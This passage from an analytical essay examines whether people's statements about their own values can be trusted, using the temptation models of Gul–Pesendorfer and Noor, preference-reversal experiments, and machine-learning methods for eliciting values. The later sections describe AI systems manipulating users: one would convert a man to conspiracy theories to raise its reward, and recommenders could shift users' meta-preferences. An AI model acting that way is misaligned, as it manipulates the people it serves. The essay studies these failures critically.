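Suppose we extend sincerity to everything the sentence implies, including that she likes smoking. Two readings then remain, one with a rational planner and one with a habit-driven planner, and she likes smoking in both. If we add the link as a claim about which reward she has, no readings remain, because she likes smoking but does not approve of liking it.

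There are two ways out of this contradiction. One is to say that by "want" Nora means a craving, and that cravings belong to her planner. She can then feel the craving and truthfully report it while her reward favors not smoking. But the observer can read her words this way only if he has already decided which of her impulses belong to her reward, and he hoped to learn that from her words.

The other is to treat the link as a claim about which want should count. A person can sincerely disown a liking she really has. On this view, the liking remains, but anyone acting on Nora's behalf should go by the reward she approves of. This makes the link a normative assumption, and it has other possible versions. For example, her approvals might count only in decisions that would change her wants. Two friends who agreed about everything Nora feels could then treat her differently. A friend who accepted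 this version would help her get a pill against cravings but would also hand her a cigarette if she asked for one tonight, while a friend who accepted the simple link would give her only the pill.

The choice of link also depends on how we describe her. If preferences are only patterns, as Steiner holds, more than one description may fit the same smoker. Ruben Bloom, a listener at Steiner's talk, suggested describing a smoker as a group of smaller agents, one of whom likes smoking while another does not. Steiner had not considered this. He could imagine a parliament in which the agents' shares of the vote change gradually, but doubted that real changes would be so smooth. Bloom thought it would work to describe the person as either one agent or several.

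This may be right for predicting what the smoker does. But if Nora contains two agents, both the liking and the objection to it are real wants, and a link has to specify how much weight each gets. If she is a single agent with one ranking, this is the flat version again, where her dislike of craving has no special authority. *Preference over preferences*, a paper on how people value the act of choosing, instead treats preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. Nora could then get what she wishes for by turning down a cigarette she still craves. But her remark is usually understood as a wish to lose the craving, which she would still have.

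One could let Nora choose among these descriptions. The post *Goodhart* proposes something similar for machines that learn human values, and counts it as bad behaviour if they model people in ways that go against those people's meta-preferences. The post acknowledges that this is self-referential but considers it acceptable. It may well be acceptable to someone who already trusts what Nora says about how she wants others to see her. But her statement about this is another higher-level remark, so the sincerity assumption has to cover it too.

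#### Do people use the link themselves?

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that our ordinary judgments of people like Nora fit the link but are misleading evidence for it. He begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers usually explain this by pointing out that she rejects it. Knobe then reverses the case, so that Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with friends who use the drug. People tend to think that this aversion does belong to her true self, although she rejects it too.

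According to Knobe, people assign to the true self whatever they think draws a person towards the good. To separate this from the effect of Sandra's own approval, he describes a student who keeps being drawn to one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. Neither subject seems better. Knobe reports that most people see the unreflective desire as more truly hers, the opposite of what the link implies.

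Knobe's post gives no figures for these judgements, which concern the desires people regard as part of someone's true self. An assistant could have good reasons to follow a person's considered wishes even if most people would identify her true self with other desires. But Knobe's argument weakens one defence of the link, which is that it only states an assumption people already share. If most people think smoking is bad, they would conclude that Nora's liking for it is not really hers, whether or not she had said anything. The test case would be a smoker's friend who dislikes cigarettes but wishes she liked them so that she could join the others outside. The simple link implies that a liking for cigarettes is the want that counts for her, and few people would accept that.

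A sincere approval can also come from a bad source. The post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich's objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose work on higher-order desires underlies much of this debate. Stanovich points out that harmful memes, ideas that spread from person to person, can infect higher-order judgements too. He compares revising one's desires to repairing a boat at sea, which means standing on some planks, possibly rotten ones, to replace others.

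This differs from scripted speech, where Nora repeats a phrase from a health campaign regardless of what she approves of. An infected Nora has absorbed the campaign and really does disapprove of her liking, so the sincerity assumption holds. But it is doubtful whether her disapproval should decide what counts as her own want. The campaign may have done her good, but someone else may have learned in the same way to disapprove of a harmless pleasure.

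### Consistency across many answers

A defender of sincerity could reply that contrary readings will fail once we ask Nora enough questions. We can easily suppose that she said one thing and meant the opposite once, but it seems much harder to suppose that she has done so for years, in different words and to different people, without ever giving herself away.

Asking about the same approval in several ways can rule out many readings. Suppose we ask Nora 20 yes-or-no questions about her approvals, with four differently worded questions on each of five topics. On smoking, for example, we ask whether she wishes she didn't want cigarettes and whether she would be glad to lose the craving. If she might have reversed any of her answers independently, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns of reversal, or just over a million. But the four questions on a topic all ask about the same approval, so if her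 answers to them agree, she must have reversed all four or none. If this holds for all five topics, only 2⁵ = 32 patterns remain, and we can rule out every reading on which she reverses only some of her answers on a topic.

The answers don't rule out any more patterns, because Nora could be sincere about smoking and contrary about generosity. To exclude such mixtures, we must assume that she treats all five topics alike. That leaves two patterns, one in which all her answers are sincere and one in which she reverses them all. The second is the reversed reading of the layered version, and asking more questions about her approvals can't rule it out. Checking her remarks about the weather doesn't help either, because she may reverse only what she says about her approvals.

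Consistency doesn't rule out scripted readings either. It excludes a Nora who can only repeat one sentence, since she also has to answer questions about generosity. But a longer script could contain suitable answers to all 20 questions, and she might have one if she grew up among people with firm views on all five topics. Xing shows that such defaults can even look like a reward. If each option has a fixed score, and someone's default favours one option over another by the difference between their scores, her choices will be perfectly consistent. A model will then fit a single set of scores to her choices, but those scores will mix her values with her defaults.

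Conversely, inconsistent answers can be true. Xing gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose the better option more often in every pair. But they pay so much more attention to the difference between the two lower options that no single set of scores can reproduce the strength of all three preferences. The usual method of fitting scores then ranks the middle option first. An observer who wanted consistent answers might distrust these people, even though the majority chose correctly in every pair.

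Varying the situation has the same strengths and limits as varying the question. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have relied on the probabilities, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

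We could distinguish these readings by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with the better hand and folds with the worse one, she seems to want the money. This works because both readings assume that she acts rationally on her estimate of his hand. But if we allow a planner that always does the opposite of what Alice wants, the flattering reward fits her new choices too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in practice we could tell what a human Alice wants from her behaviour elsewhere, but add that we already make many normative assumptions when we do.

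*Using lying to detect human values* offers a better reason to doubt the reading on which Nora reverses only her approvals. It suggests that people carry a model of their own values, and that evolution reused this model for interpreting other people. If Nora reports her approvals by consulting such a model, much as she reports the weather by consulting her memory, it would be odd for her to report the weather correctly but reverse her approvals. The post also claims that we use the self-model to define what our values are. If so, the link between her approvals and her values would hold by definition for any approvals the model contains. But someone who thinks that Nora's enjoyment of her evening cigarette is also one of her values would reject that definition, and her answers to the 20 questions give him no reason to accept it.

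## Can people's higher-level choices and statements be taken at face value?

The sincerity assumption would be easier to accept if people's higher-level behaviour turned out to be careful and stable. Economists and psychologists have studied several forms of this behaviour, including the limits people place on their own future choices, the rules they want their choices to follow, and the reasons they give for their opinions. Choices seem a safer guide than words because they can require people to give something up. A smoker might tell her doctor she wants to quit just to please him, but politeness would not explain why she pays a friend to lock up her cigarettes.

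### Choosing what to choose from

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, worked out how to infer a person's temptations from her choices among menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She isn't hungry yet and prefers the vegetarian dish, but she knows she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime if she can order one, so she picks a vegetarian restaurant. Someone who felt no temptation would have no reason to avoid a restaurant that served both, since she could ignore the hamburger.

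Their model gives each option x two scores. The commitment utility u(x) is how much she values x when it is the only thing available. The temptation utility v(x) is how strongly x tempts her when she could have it. At lunchtime she chooses the option with the highest total of the two. In the morning, she values a menu A at

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

The first part is the total score of the option she will choose. The second part subtracts the temptation utility of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she chooses it. If she resists that option, the cost of self-control is the difference between its temptation utility and that of the option she chooses.

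Suppose Nora will finish her lunch with an apple (u = 4, v = 0) or a slice of cake (u = 1, v = 2).

| Menu | What she eats | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple only | Apple | (4 + 0) − 0 | 4 |
| Apple and cake | Apple | (4 + 0) − 2 | 2 |
| Cake only | Cake | (1 + 2) − 2 | 1 |

Nora eats the apple whether or not there is cake, but resisting the cake lowers her utility by 2. An observer who saw only her lunches couldn't tell her from someone who likes apples more and feels no temptation. But their choices among menus differ. The other person would value the first two menus equally, while Nora prefers the one without cake.

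The observer can also recover the numbers by offering Nora lotteries. She is indifferent between the menu with both items and a lottery, fixed in advance, that gives her the apple with a probability of one third and the cake otherwise, because 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. To measure temptation, he can replace the cake on the menu with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of cake and a 10% chance of a pastry. If the pastry's temptation utility is 3, the lottery's is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. As long as Nora would still choose the apple, the value of the menu falls from 2 to 1.9. Although she eats neither the cake nor the pastry, dividing that fall of 0.1 by the 10% chance shows that the pastry is one unit more tempting than the cake.

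Gul and Pesendorfer prove that for people with some self-control, apart from a few special cases, menu choices determine both u and v up to the unit of measurement and the zero points. They get a unique answer by fixing the planner, since they assume that Nora foresees what she will do at lunch, weighs the temptation correctly, and makes no mistake when she chooses a menu. Their result therefore does not contradict Theorem 1, by which behaviour is compatible with every reward.

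Without that assumption, the same choices fit other explanations. Perhaps Nora values cake more than apples, but a diet column she reads over breakfast scares her away from cake. Then she makes her mistake in the morning, and her lunchtime craving is the better guide to what she wants. She would still rank the menus in the same order and accept the same lotteries.

Menu choices can show that the model doesn't fit someone. For example, the model requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu that combines them must fall between the two. Nora passes this test, since 2 lies between 4 and 1. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that some people might fail it because temptations add up, so that the combined menu is worse than either. But if someone passes every test, we learn only that her choices have the right structure, not that u is what she really wants.

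Gul and Pesendorfer compare their model with an older one by Robert Strotz, in which the morning self and the lunchtime self have different preferences. For people who always give in to temptation, the two models predict the same behaviour, so watching her choose restaurants won't settle which is right. In Strotz's model, removing the cake helps one self at the expense of the other, so it can never be a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has only one self, and removing the cake makes her unambiguously better off.

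### When the menu is tempting as well

Noor (2011), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, models a person who can be tempted even when choosing a menu. Suppose the cake's temptation utility for Nora is 5 instead of 2. She would then give in at lunch, because the cake's total score of 6 beats the apple's 4. By Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the menu with both items is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so she should choose the menu with only the apple, which is worth 4. But the thought of cake may already tempt her in the morning, when she chooses the menu.

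In a simplified version of Noor's model, we add to each menu's value a fraction (here 0.8) of the temptation utility of its most tempting item.

| Menu | Value by the original formula | Pull of the most tempting item | Score that decides her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Apple and cake | 1 | 5 | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 |
| Cake only | 1 | 5 | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 |

Nora now prefers the menu with both items to the apple alone, and is indifferent between that menu and the cake alone. An observer using Gul and Pesendorfer's method would conclude that she values the cake more than the apple and that the cake doesn't tempt her. In fact, she thinks she should have the apple, and she turned down the chance to commit to it because the cake tempted her.

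Observing an even earlier choice wouldn't help. If a restaurant tempts Nora because it serves cake, a street can tempt her because it has that restaurant. Noor points out that the same problem affects choices among menus of menus, and choices at every higher order. Other models of this kind avoid it by assuming an initial period in which nothing tempts her. Noor objects that it isn't clear how anyone would identify Nora's ranking in such a period, or whether it is observable at all.

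Noor assumes that people judge better at a distance. He observes that when we want to show a friend that he smokes against his own better judgement, we ask how he would feel about his children smoking. Noor's formal model represents distance as delay. An observer asks a person to choose between an apple and a slice of cake, to be received t days later, and repeats the question with longer and longer delays. As t grows, the person's ranking approaches a limit, which Noor takes to be her normative preference, meaning her own view of what she should choose.

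In our example, once we allow for ordinary discounting, each day of delay weakens the temptation by a fifth. With a delay of t days, the apple still scores 4, while the cake scores 1 + 5 × 0.8ᵗ.

| Delay in days | Apple | Cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | Cake |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Cake |
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 | Cake |
| 3 | 4 | 3.56 | Apple |
| 10 | 4 | 1.54 | Apple |

Nora's plans about restaurants change in the same way. On Monday she would choose the restaurant without cake for Thursday, but by Tuesday she would rather keep the cake available. Committing herself and backing out are both higher-level choices, so an observer who trusts such choices has to decide which one to trust.

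There is good evidence that people choose differently when outcomes are far in the future. In experiments that Noor cites, people choose a small reward now over a larger one later, but choose the larger one when both rewards are far off. The experiments don't show that the distant choice is better. Someone who signs up for a dawn run three weeks ahead may forget how tired she will be, and would then judge better the night before. Noor limits his assumption to stable circumstances. If Nora expects her preferences to change, her distant choices will reflect that expectation as well as her views about what she should eat now.

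Noor therefore replaces the assumption that menu choices are free of error with the assumption that very distant choices are. This may well be an improvement, but it is still a normative assumption, and it matters here because the two methods give opposite answers about whether Nora values apples or cake more.

Nora's refusal to commit could also have nothing to do with temptation. *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (Stovall, 2018) models someone who expects temptation but is unsure what would be best. Such a person wants to keep her options open at first and to be able to commit later. If Nora keeps the cake on the menu, she may be giving in to temptation, she may value cake more, or she may not have decided yet what she ought to want.

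The decision to accept a commitment can be just as hard to interpret. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members some contracts that committed them to more visits and others that committed them to fewer. Economists usually take demand for the first kind as a sign that people know they have a self-control problem. But some members also accepted the second kind, and those who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other. If we read their choices as Gul and Pesendorfer read menu choices, the same people are tempted both to skip exercise and to overdo it. It seems more likely that some of them chose carelessly or tend to accept whatever they are offered.

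### Rules that people endorse and then break

Most people have a meta-preference for consistent choices, yet in many experiments they have broken simple rules of consistency. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people consider these violations mistakes. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six rules from decision theory. These included transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C) and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (if you choose A from A, B and C, you should still choose A when C is removed).

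Participants first decided, for each rule, whether to let it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each rule they had endorsed next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

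Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to test whether people would endorse any rule they were shown. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A. About 85% of participants endorsed the ordinary rules and about 10% endorsed the opposites, so most understood what they were endorsing.

Endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had preferred to choose for themselves broke it 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

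| Response | Ordinary rules (468 violations) | Opposite rules (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

In more than a third of cases, participants continued to endorse a rule while standing by the choices that broke it. Some may have been tired, since participants left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where participants had to pay a dollar to decline a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

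Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. They trust the revised choices because participants had more information by then, since they could see both the rule and what it implied. This is sensible, and the difference between the two columns suggests that participants weren't just complying with what was on the screen. But the revised choices contain errors too. In a fifth of the cases involving opposite rules, people changed their choices to fit a rule that hardly anyone would defend.

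The difference between the columns disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people. They tested only the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of violations, and the rate for the opposite rule was also 31%.

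Less reflective participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom more often than more reflective ones did. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the axiom had been the hardest to make. This person may have used the axiom to settle a close decision rather than to correct an error.

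Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment. The original analysis had pooled the six rules and counted every violation separately, which gave more weight to participants with many violations and to rules with more lottery questions. After correcting for this and analysing each rule separately, they found that participants favoured the rule over its opposite in their revisions only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their new online experiment, with 451 people, covered the independence of irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the original findings with smaller effects.

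Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. The original experiment was also too small to find a difference for some rules, including two of the opposite rules, which had only seven and eight violations. People do seem to regard some of their inconsistencies as mistakes, but we can't assume that they would say the same about violations of every rule they endorse.

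Even when people do revise their choices, it can remain unclear why they made the original ones. Noor describes someone who chooses salad over a burger. If a large burger is also available, it whets her appetite, and she settles for the ordinary burger as a compromise. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and she might well call it a mistake and change her answer. If she had overlooked something, noticing it once could be enough to prevent a repeat, but if she had a craving, she may revise her stated answer and still order the burger the next day.

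### Defending opinions and judging oneself

The independence axiom is also central to the Allais paradox, which Slovic and Tversky studied in 1974. Leonard Savage, a statistician who defended the axiom, found that one of his preferences conflicted with it. He changed the preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Some of Slovic and Tversky's participants also changed their minds after hearing an argument. But Bayle and colleagues point out that violations persisted after people had heard the case for the axiom, and that Humphrey and Kruse found the same when they repeated the study in 2024.

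If an argument changes people's minds, an observer will get different self-assessments from them before and after it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and Humphrey and Kruse's as involving some "education" or "preaching". It also notes that people who break the axioms may do so on purpose and consider it rational.

A good spoken explanation is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to fill in a survey about moral questions, then secretly reversed some of the statements that participants had rated. When participants went back over their answers, many did not notice the change and gave reasons for the opposite of what they had originally said. People can apparently explain views they rejected a few minutes earlier, so if Nora explained at length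 why she wants to be rid of her craving for cigarettes, a friend might believe her more readily than the explanation warrants.

Armstrong and Mindermann object that question order affects people's judgements about their own values, a finding from a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Scopelliti and colleagues, who found in 2015 that people are partly blind to their own biases. If so, someone may say that her judgement is sound because she cannot see what is wrong with it.

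Findings like these can reasonably change how much an observer learns from what Nora says. Her remark raised the first friend's probability that she dislikes smoking from 31% to 57% when he thought her speech 70% likely to be sincere. Suppose he now reads about the reversed survey and changes the chances of sincere, contrary and scripted speech to 50%, 10% and 40%. The same remark then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 instead of 3, so his probability rises only to 44%, and he no longer thinks she probably dislikes smoking.

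### Deciding which answer is the mistake

These experiments show that higher-level behaviour is often inconsistent. An observer needs a standard to say which of two inconsistent answers is wrong, and several standards are consistent with the data. The table applies three possible standards to the 468 cases in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke an ordinary rule they had endorsed.

| Answer with authority | Cases where the lottery choices were mistaken | Cases where endorsing the rule was mistaken |
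|---|---|---|
| The final answer | 47% | 13% |
| The original endorsement | 100% | 0% |
| The original lottery choices | 0% | 100% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck use the first standard, which leaves the remaining 40% of cases undecided. Someone who thinks people judge a rule best in general terms, before a particular gamble distracts them, might prefer the second. The third also has some support, because a rule can sound attractive until we see what it requires, and people often learn what they care about from particular cases. What every participant did is the same under all three standards.

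The same problem comes up in the other studies. The original answers of participants who defended the reversed statement in the 2012 survey may not have been their real views. Perhaps they had ticked a box without much thought and formed an opinion only when they had to give reasons. The effect that Schuman and Ludwig found need not be an error either. The title of their paper, *The norm of even-handedness in surveys as in life*, suggests that people may adjust a later answer to be fair in light of an earlier one. Someone who values fairness could then defend both answers.

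Some errors seem not to depend on any such standard. A participant who reads a $15 prize as $50 and chooses accordingly has surely made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she fully understood the rule and her choices. An observer can test understanding. In the online experiment, participants who did better on comprehension questions were more likely to endorse the independence axiom, and those who did worse were more likely to endorse its opposite.

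This is a good reason to give less weight to answers from people who have misunderstood the question. It still requires the premise that the choice someone makes with correct information better reflects what she wants. Hardly anyone would reject that premise, but it is false if Nora is indifferent to everything or wants the opposite of what she pursues. The premise also doesn't help when people understand the question and still give conflicting answers. Nora may know all about the health risks of smoking and the pleasure she gets from it, and still approve of her liking for cigarettes when asked in the evening but not when asked in the morning.

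Finally, like the 20 questions about Nora's approvals, these experiments could not have detected the reversed meta-planner. A participant with this planner would endorse transitivity, reject its opposite, and respond to conflicts just as the others did.

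## What do methods that ask people about their own values assume?

Several machine learning methods use people's statements about what they want. Each makes some version of the sincerity assumption about people's answers and the linking assumption about what follows from them. Designers seldom label these assumptions, so readers have to look for them in the formulas and the instructions to participants.

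### Recommender systems that ask

Recommender systems choose which films, posts or videos to show each user, and learn mostly from clicks and other behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes an example from Schuster and Lazar of someone who falls for clickbait about faded celebrities but would prefer not to. She might click on the same links if she were content with her taste. The paper concludes that designers cannot infer such second-order preferences from behavioural data, and that a better recommender could hardly avoid asking users about them. But her answers are also behaviour, so a designer can learn from them only by assuming something about how she answers.

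Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest that a recommender tell a user which tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether they match her preferences more broadly. If she said no, it would treat her viewing as an anomaly. It would also ask for her consent before recommending something likely to change her tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

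Suppose a user has watched 30 musicals and answers no. She may be disowning a guilty pleasure, or she may be embarrassed to admit she likes them. The proposal assumes that her answer is correct, and its link gives that one answer more weight than the 30 films. Ashton and Franklin point out that people who have a guilty pleasure don't necessarily want to lose it. A recommender that stopped showing her musicals would therefore need a stronger link than one that only stopped treating them as her favourite genre.

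Ashton and Franklin have not tested the proposal. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing her wish to be healthy. Stable answers are easier to use, but stability doesn't show that they reflect a person's values, because someone reciting a script would give the most stable answers. They also concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her tastes with her approval. Asking her again would not reveal this, because by then she would sincerely approve.

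Even sincere requests can conflict. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is a recommender that users steer in their own words. Its training data include "aspirational" requests for help in developing an appreciation of something, and one-time requests for, say, something short. Someone who wants to learn to love long silent films may also want a short comedy tonight. She means both requests, so the designer needs a link to decide which should determine tonight's list.

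There is good evidence that asking people about their first-order preferences is useful. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of the film-rating site MovieLens. Members' stated expectations of films they had not seen predicted their later ratings better than a working recommender did, and better than models trained on tens of millions of ratings. But the later ratings are also self-reported. If a member rates art films highly because she thinks she ought to like them, she may predict her own ratings well, and the study would count her expectations as accurate.

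### The choice of how to give feedback

People also reveal something by how they choose to communicate. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model every kind of feedback to a robot as a choice among options. A person might demonstrate a task, push the robot's arm to correct it, give a spoken instruction or switch the robot off. Because the reward r scores the robot's movements and not words or pushes, a grounding function ψ translates each option into a movement. The probability that she chooses option c from a set C is

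P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The number β measures how rational she is. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is large she nearly always picks the best option.

When several kinds of feedback are available, she first has to choose one, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. Let Vᵢ be the expected reward if she uses kind i, given how she would go on to use it. Then

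P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ),

where β₀ measures how well she chooses between kinds.

In one of their simulations, a robot is heading for lava, and every available correction would still send it through the lava. Suppose switching the robot off is worth 0, and correcting it is worth −1 if lava is harmful and 1 if it is harmless. With β₀ = 2, the person switches it off with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, if lava is harmful, and about 12% if it is not. Seeing her switch it off therefore multiplies the odds that lava is harmful by about 7.4.

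Robots that took the meta-choice into account ruled out more rewards and had lower regret than robots that ignored it. But the people in these experiments were simulated with the same formula. Jeon and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong value of β₀. Regret was high when the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at random and the robot assumed that she chose carefully. Real people might also choose for other reasons, such as using the switch because the robot's arm is too heavy to push. Jeon and colleagues suggest extending the model to include such effort.

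The sincerity assumption is that β and β₀ are positive. If β₀ were −2 in the lava example, the same use of the switch would divide the odds by 7.4. A robot could detect the negative β₀ if it estimated β₀ and trusted the person's choices within each kind of feedback, because her corrections would then conflict with her meta-choices. But it could not detect the reversal if every β were negative as well as β₀. If we replace r by −r and flip the sign of every β, each product β · r stays the same, so her choices within each kind keep their probabilities. Each Vᵢ and β₀ also change sign, so her meta-choices keep their probabilities too. Jeon and colleagues mention an anti-rational person with a negative β, but they test wrong values of β₀ only from 0 to 10.

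The link is that the same reward r governs both levels. The model therefore cannot represent Nora's wish not to want cigarettes. If she told the robot about it, the grounding function would have to translate her remark into a movement. The robot might bring her a cigarette because she wants one, refuse to bring one, or fetch a pill against cravings. Whoever writes the grounding function has to choose one of these, and thereby chooses a link.

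### Judging wants that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that a person has a single reward function. In its model, her reward function depends on her cognitive state, which the system's actions can change. The designer then has to decide which of her successive reward functions to use to evaluate each step.

In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates seeing them at −100 at first, but at 100 once he believes them. If doing nothing scores 0 and each step is judged by the reward he has at that moment, two steps of conspiracy theories total 0 and three total 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. The table shows what the system should do under each of eight possible objectives if he starts out as a sceptic.

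| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His at each moment | Converts him if it plans far enough ahead |
| Final reward | His at the end | Converts him |
| Initial reward | His at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | His as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | His at each moment, but the system may not alter how his wants develop | Leaves him alone |
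| Myopic | His now, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | That of one reward the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | That of every reward he could have, all of which must rate the plan at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone |

Most of these objectives protect the sceptic, but they fail in other cases. If the man already believes the theories, an assistant that follows his initial reward will keep showing them to him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. ParetoUD avoids harm by the standard of any of a person's rewards, but in many settings it permits only inaction.

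Each objective is a linking assumption. On sincerity, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows the person's possible rewards. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with full knowledge of stated preferences. But their objectives therefore don't protect against false reports. For example, ParetoUD guarantees a plan at least as good as inaction according to every reward the system considers. If the person's reports reversed all her rewards, the same plan would be at most as good as inaction according to each of her true ones.

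They also point out that our verdict can change with the story even when the mathematics stays the same. We might welcome the same influence, with the same numbers, if the system were teaching a reluctant man to enjoy opera. Even a designer who knew every reward and every effect of the system's actions would need a further premise about which changes are legitimate.

The man's own view of being converted does not supply that premise, because the sceptic would object to the conversion and the believer would approve of it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such meta-preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting rewards score changes from one reward to another. The designer would still have to choose between the sceptic's score and the believer's. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a measure of "reflective endorsement", which is whether a person would support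 what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. Taken alone, this measure would count a successful conversion as a success. The paper also leaves open how to elicit the person's final judgement.

### Asking which values are wiser

One could ask people which changes in values are improvements, instead of choosing a moment in a person's life. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and considered how the chatbot should respond.

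GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. If she began with a slogan, it asked what she had paid attention to when she made similar choices, or what someone she admired would pay attention to. It left out considerations that were only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend needs it to be open, but she may value its intimacy for its own sake. GPT-4 put the remaining considerations on a "values card", which the participant could edit. On the abortion question, one consideration was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience.

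Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. By the study's definition, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. When a majority judged the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. With PageRank, if people prefer A to B and D to A, the votes for A also help D.

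The sincerity assumption is that cards describe what participants really attend to and that votes report what they really find wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are somewhat hard for well-meaning participants to fabricate, because only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what to look for when applying it. This is plausible for a person who has merely picked up a slogan. But the interviewer may ask about a role model, so a participant could describe the habits of someone she admires but does not resemble.

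To test the argument, researchers asked participants whether the values drawn from their interviews expressed what they cared about. Agreement was high regardless of how ideological participants' opening messages had been, which suggests that the interview did not leave people who began with strong slogans feeling misrepresented. However, the test only compares a participant's statements with each other, and someone who had sincerely mistaken her role model's values for her own would also agree.

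The graph can reveal careless voting, which would tend to produce more cycles, and the majority would outvote a few people who reversed their answers. But if everyone called the less wise value wiser, every arrow would point the other way. This would create no new cycles, so the graph would look just as coherent, with the wrong values at the top.

A more realistic worry is that the stories persuade people. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway a vote. Researchers could test this by adding an equally convincing story in which the person changes in the opposite direction, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck offered people the opposite of each rule. If participants approved of both stories, their votes would reflect the writing more than their values.

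One result draws on evidence from outside the votes. In 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As the researchers added more votes, this value rose in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in the ordering by direct vote count. They take the rise as evidence that the method brings out expertise. The result is encouraging if people with relevant experience have better values on the subject, which is a reasonable assumption but a normative one.

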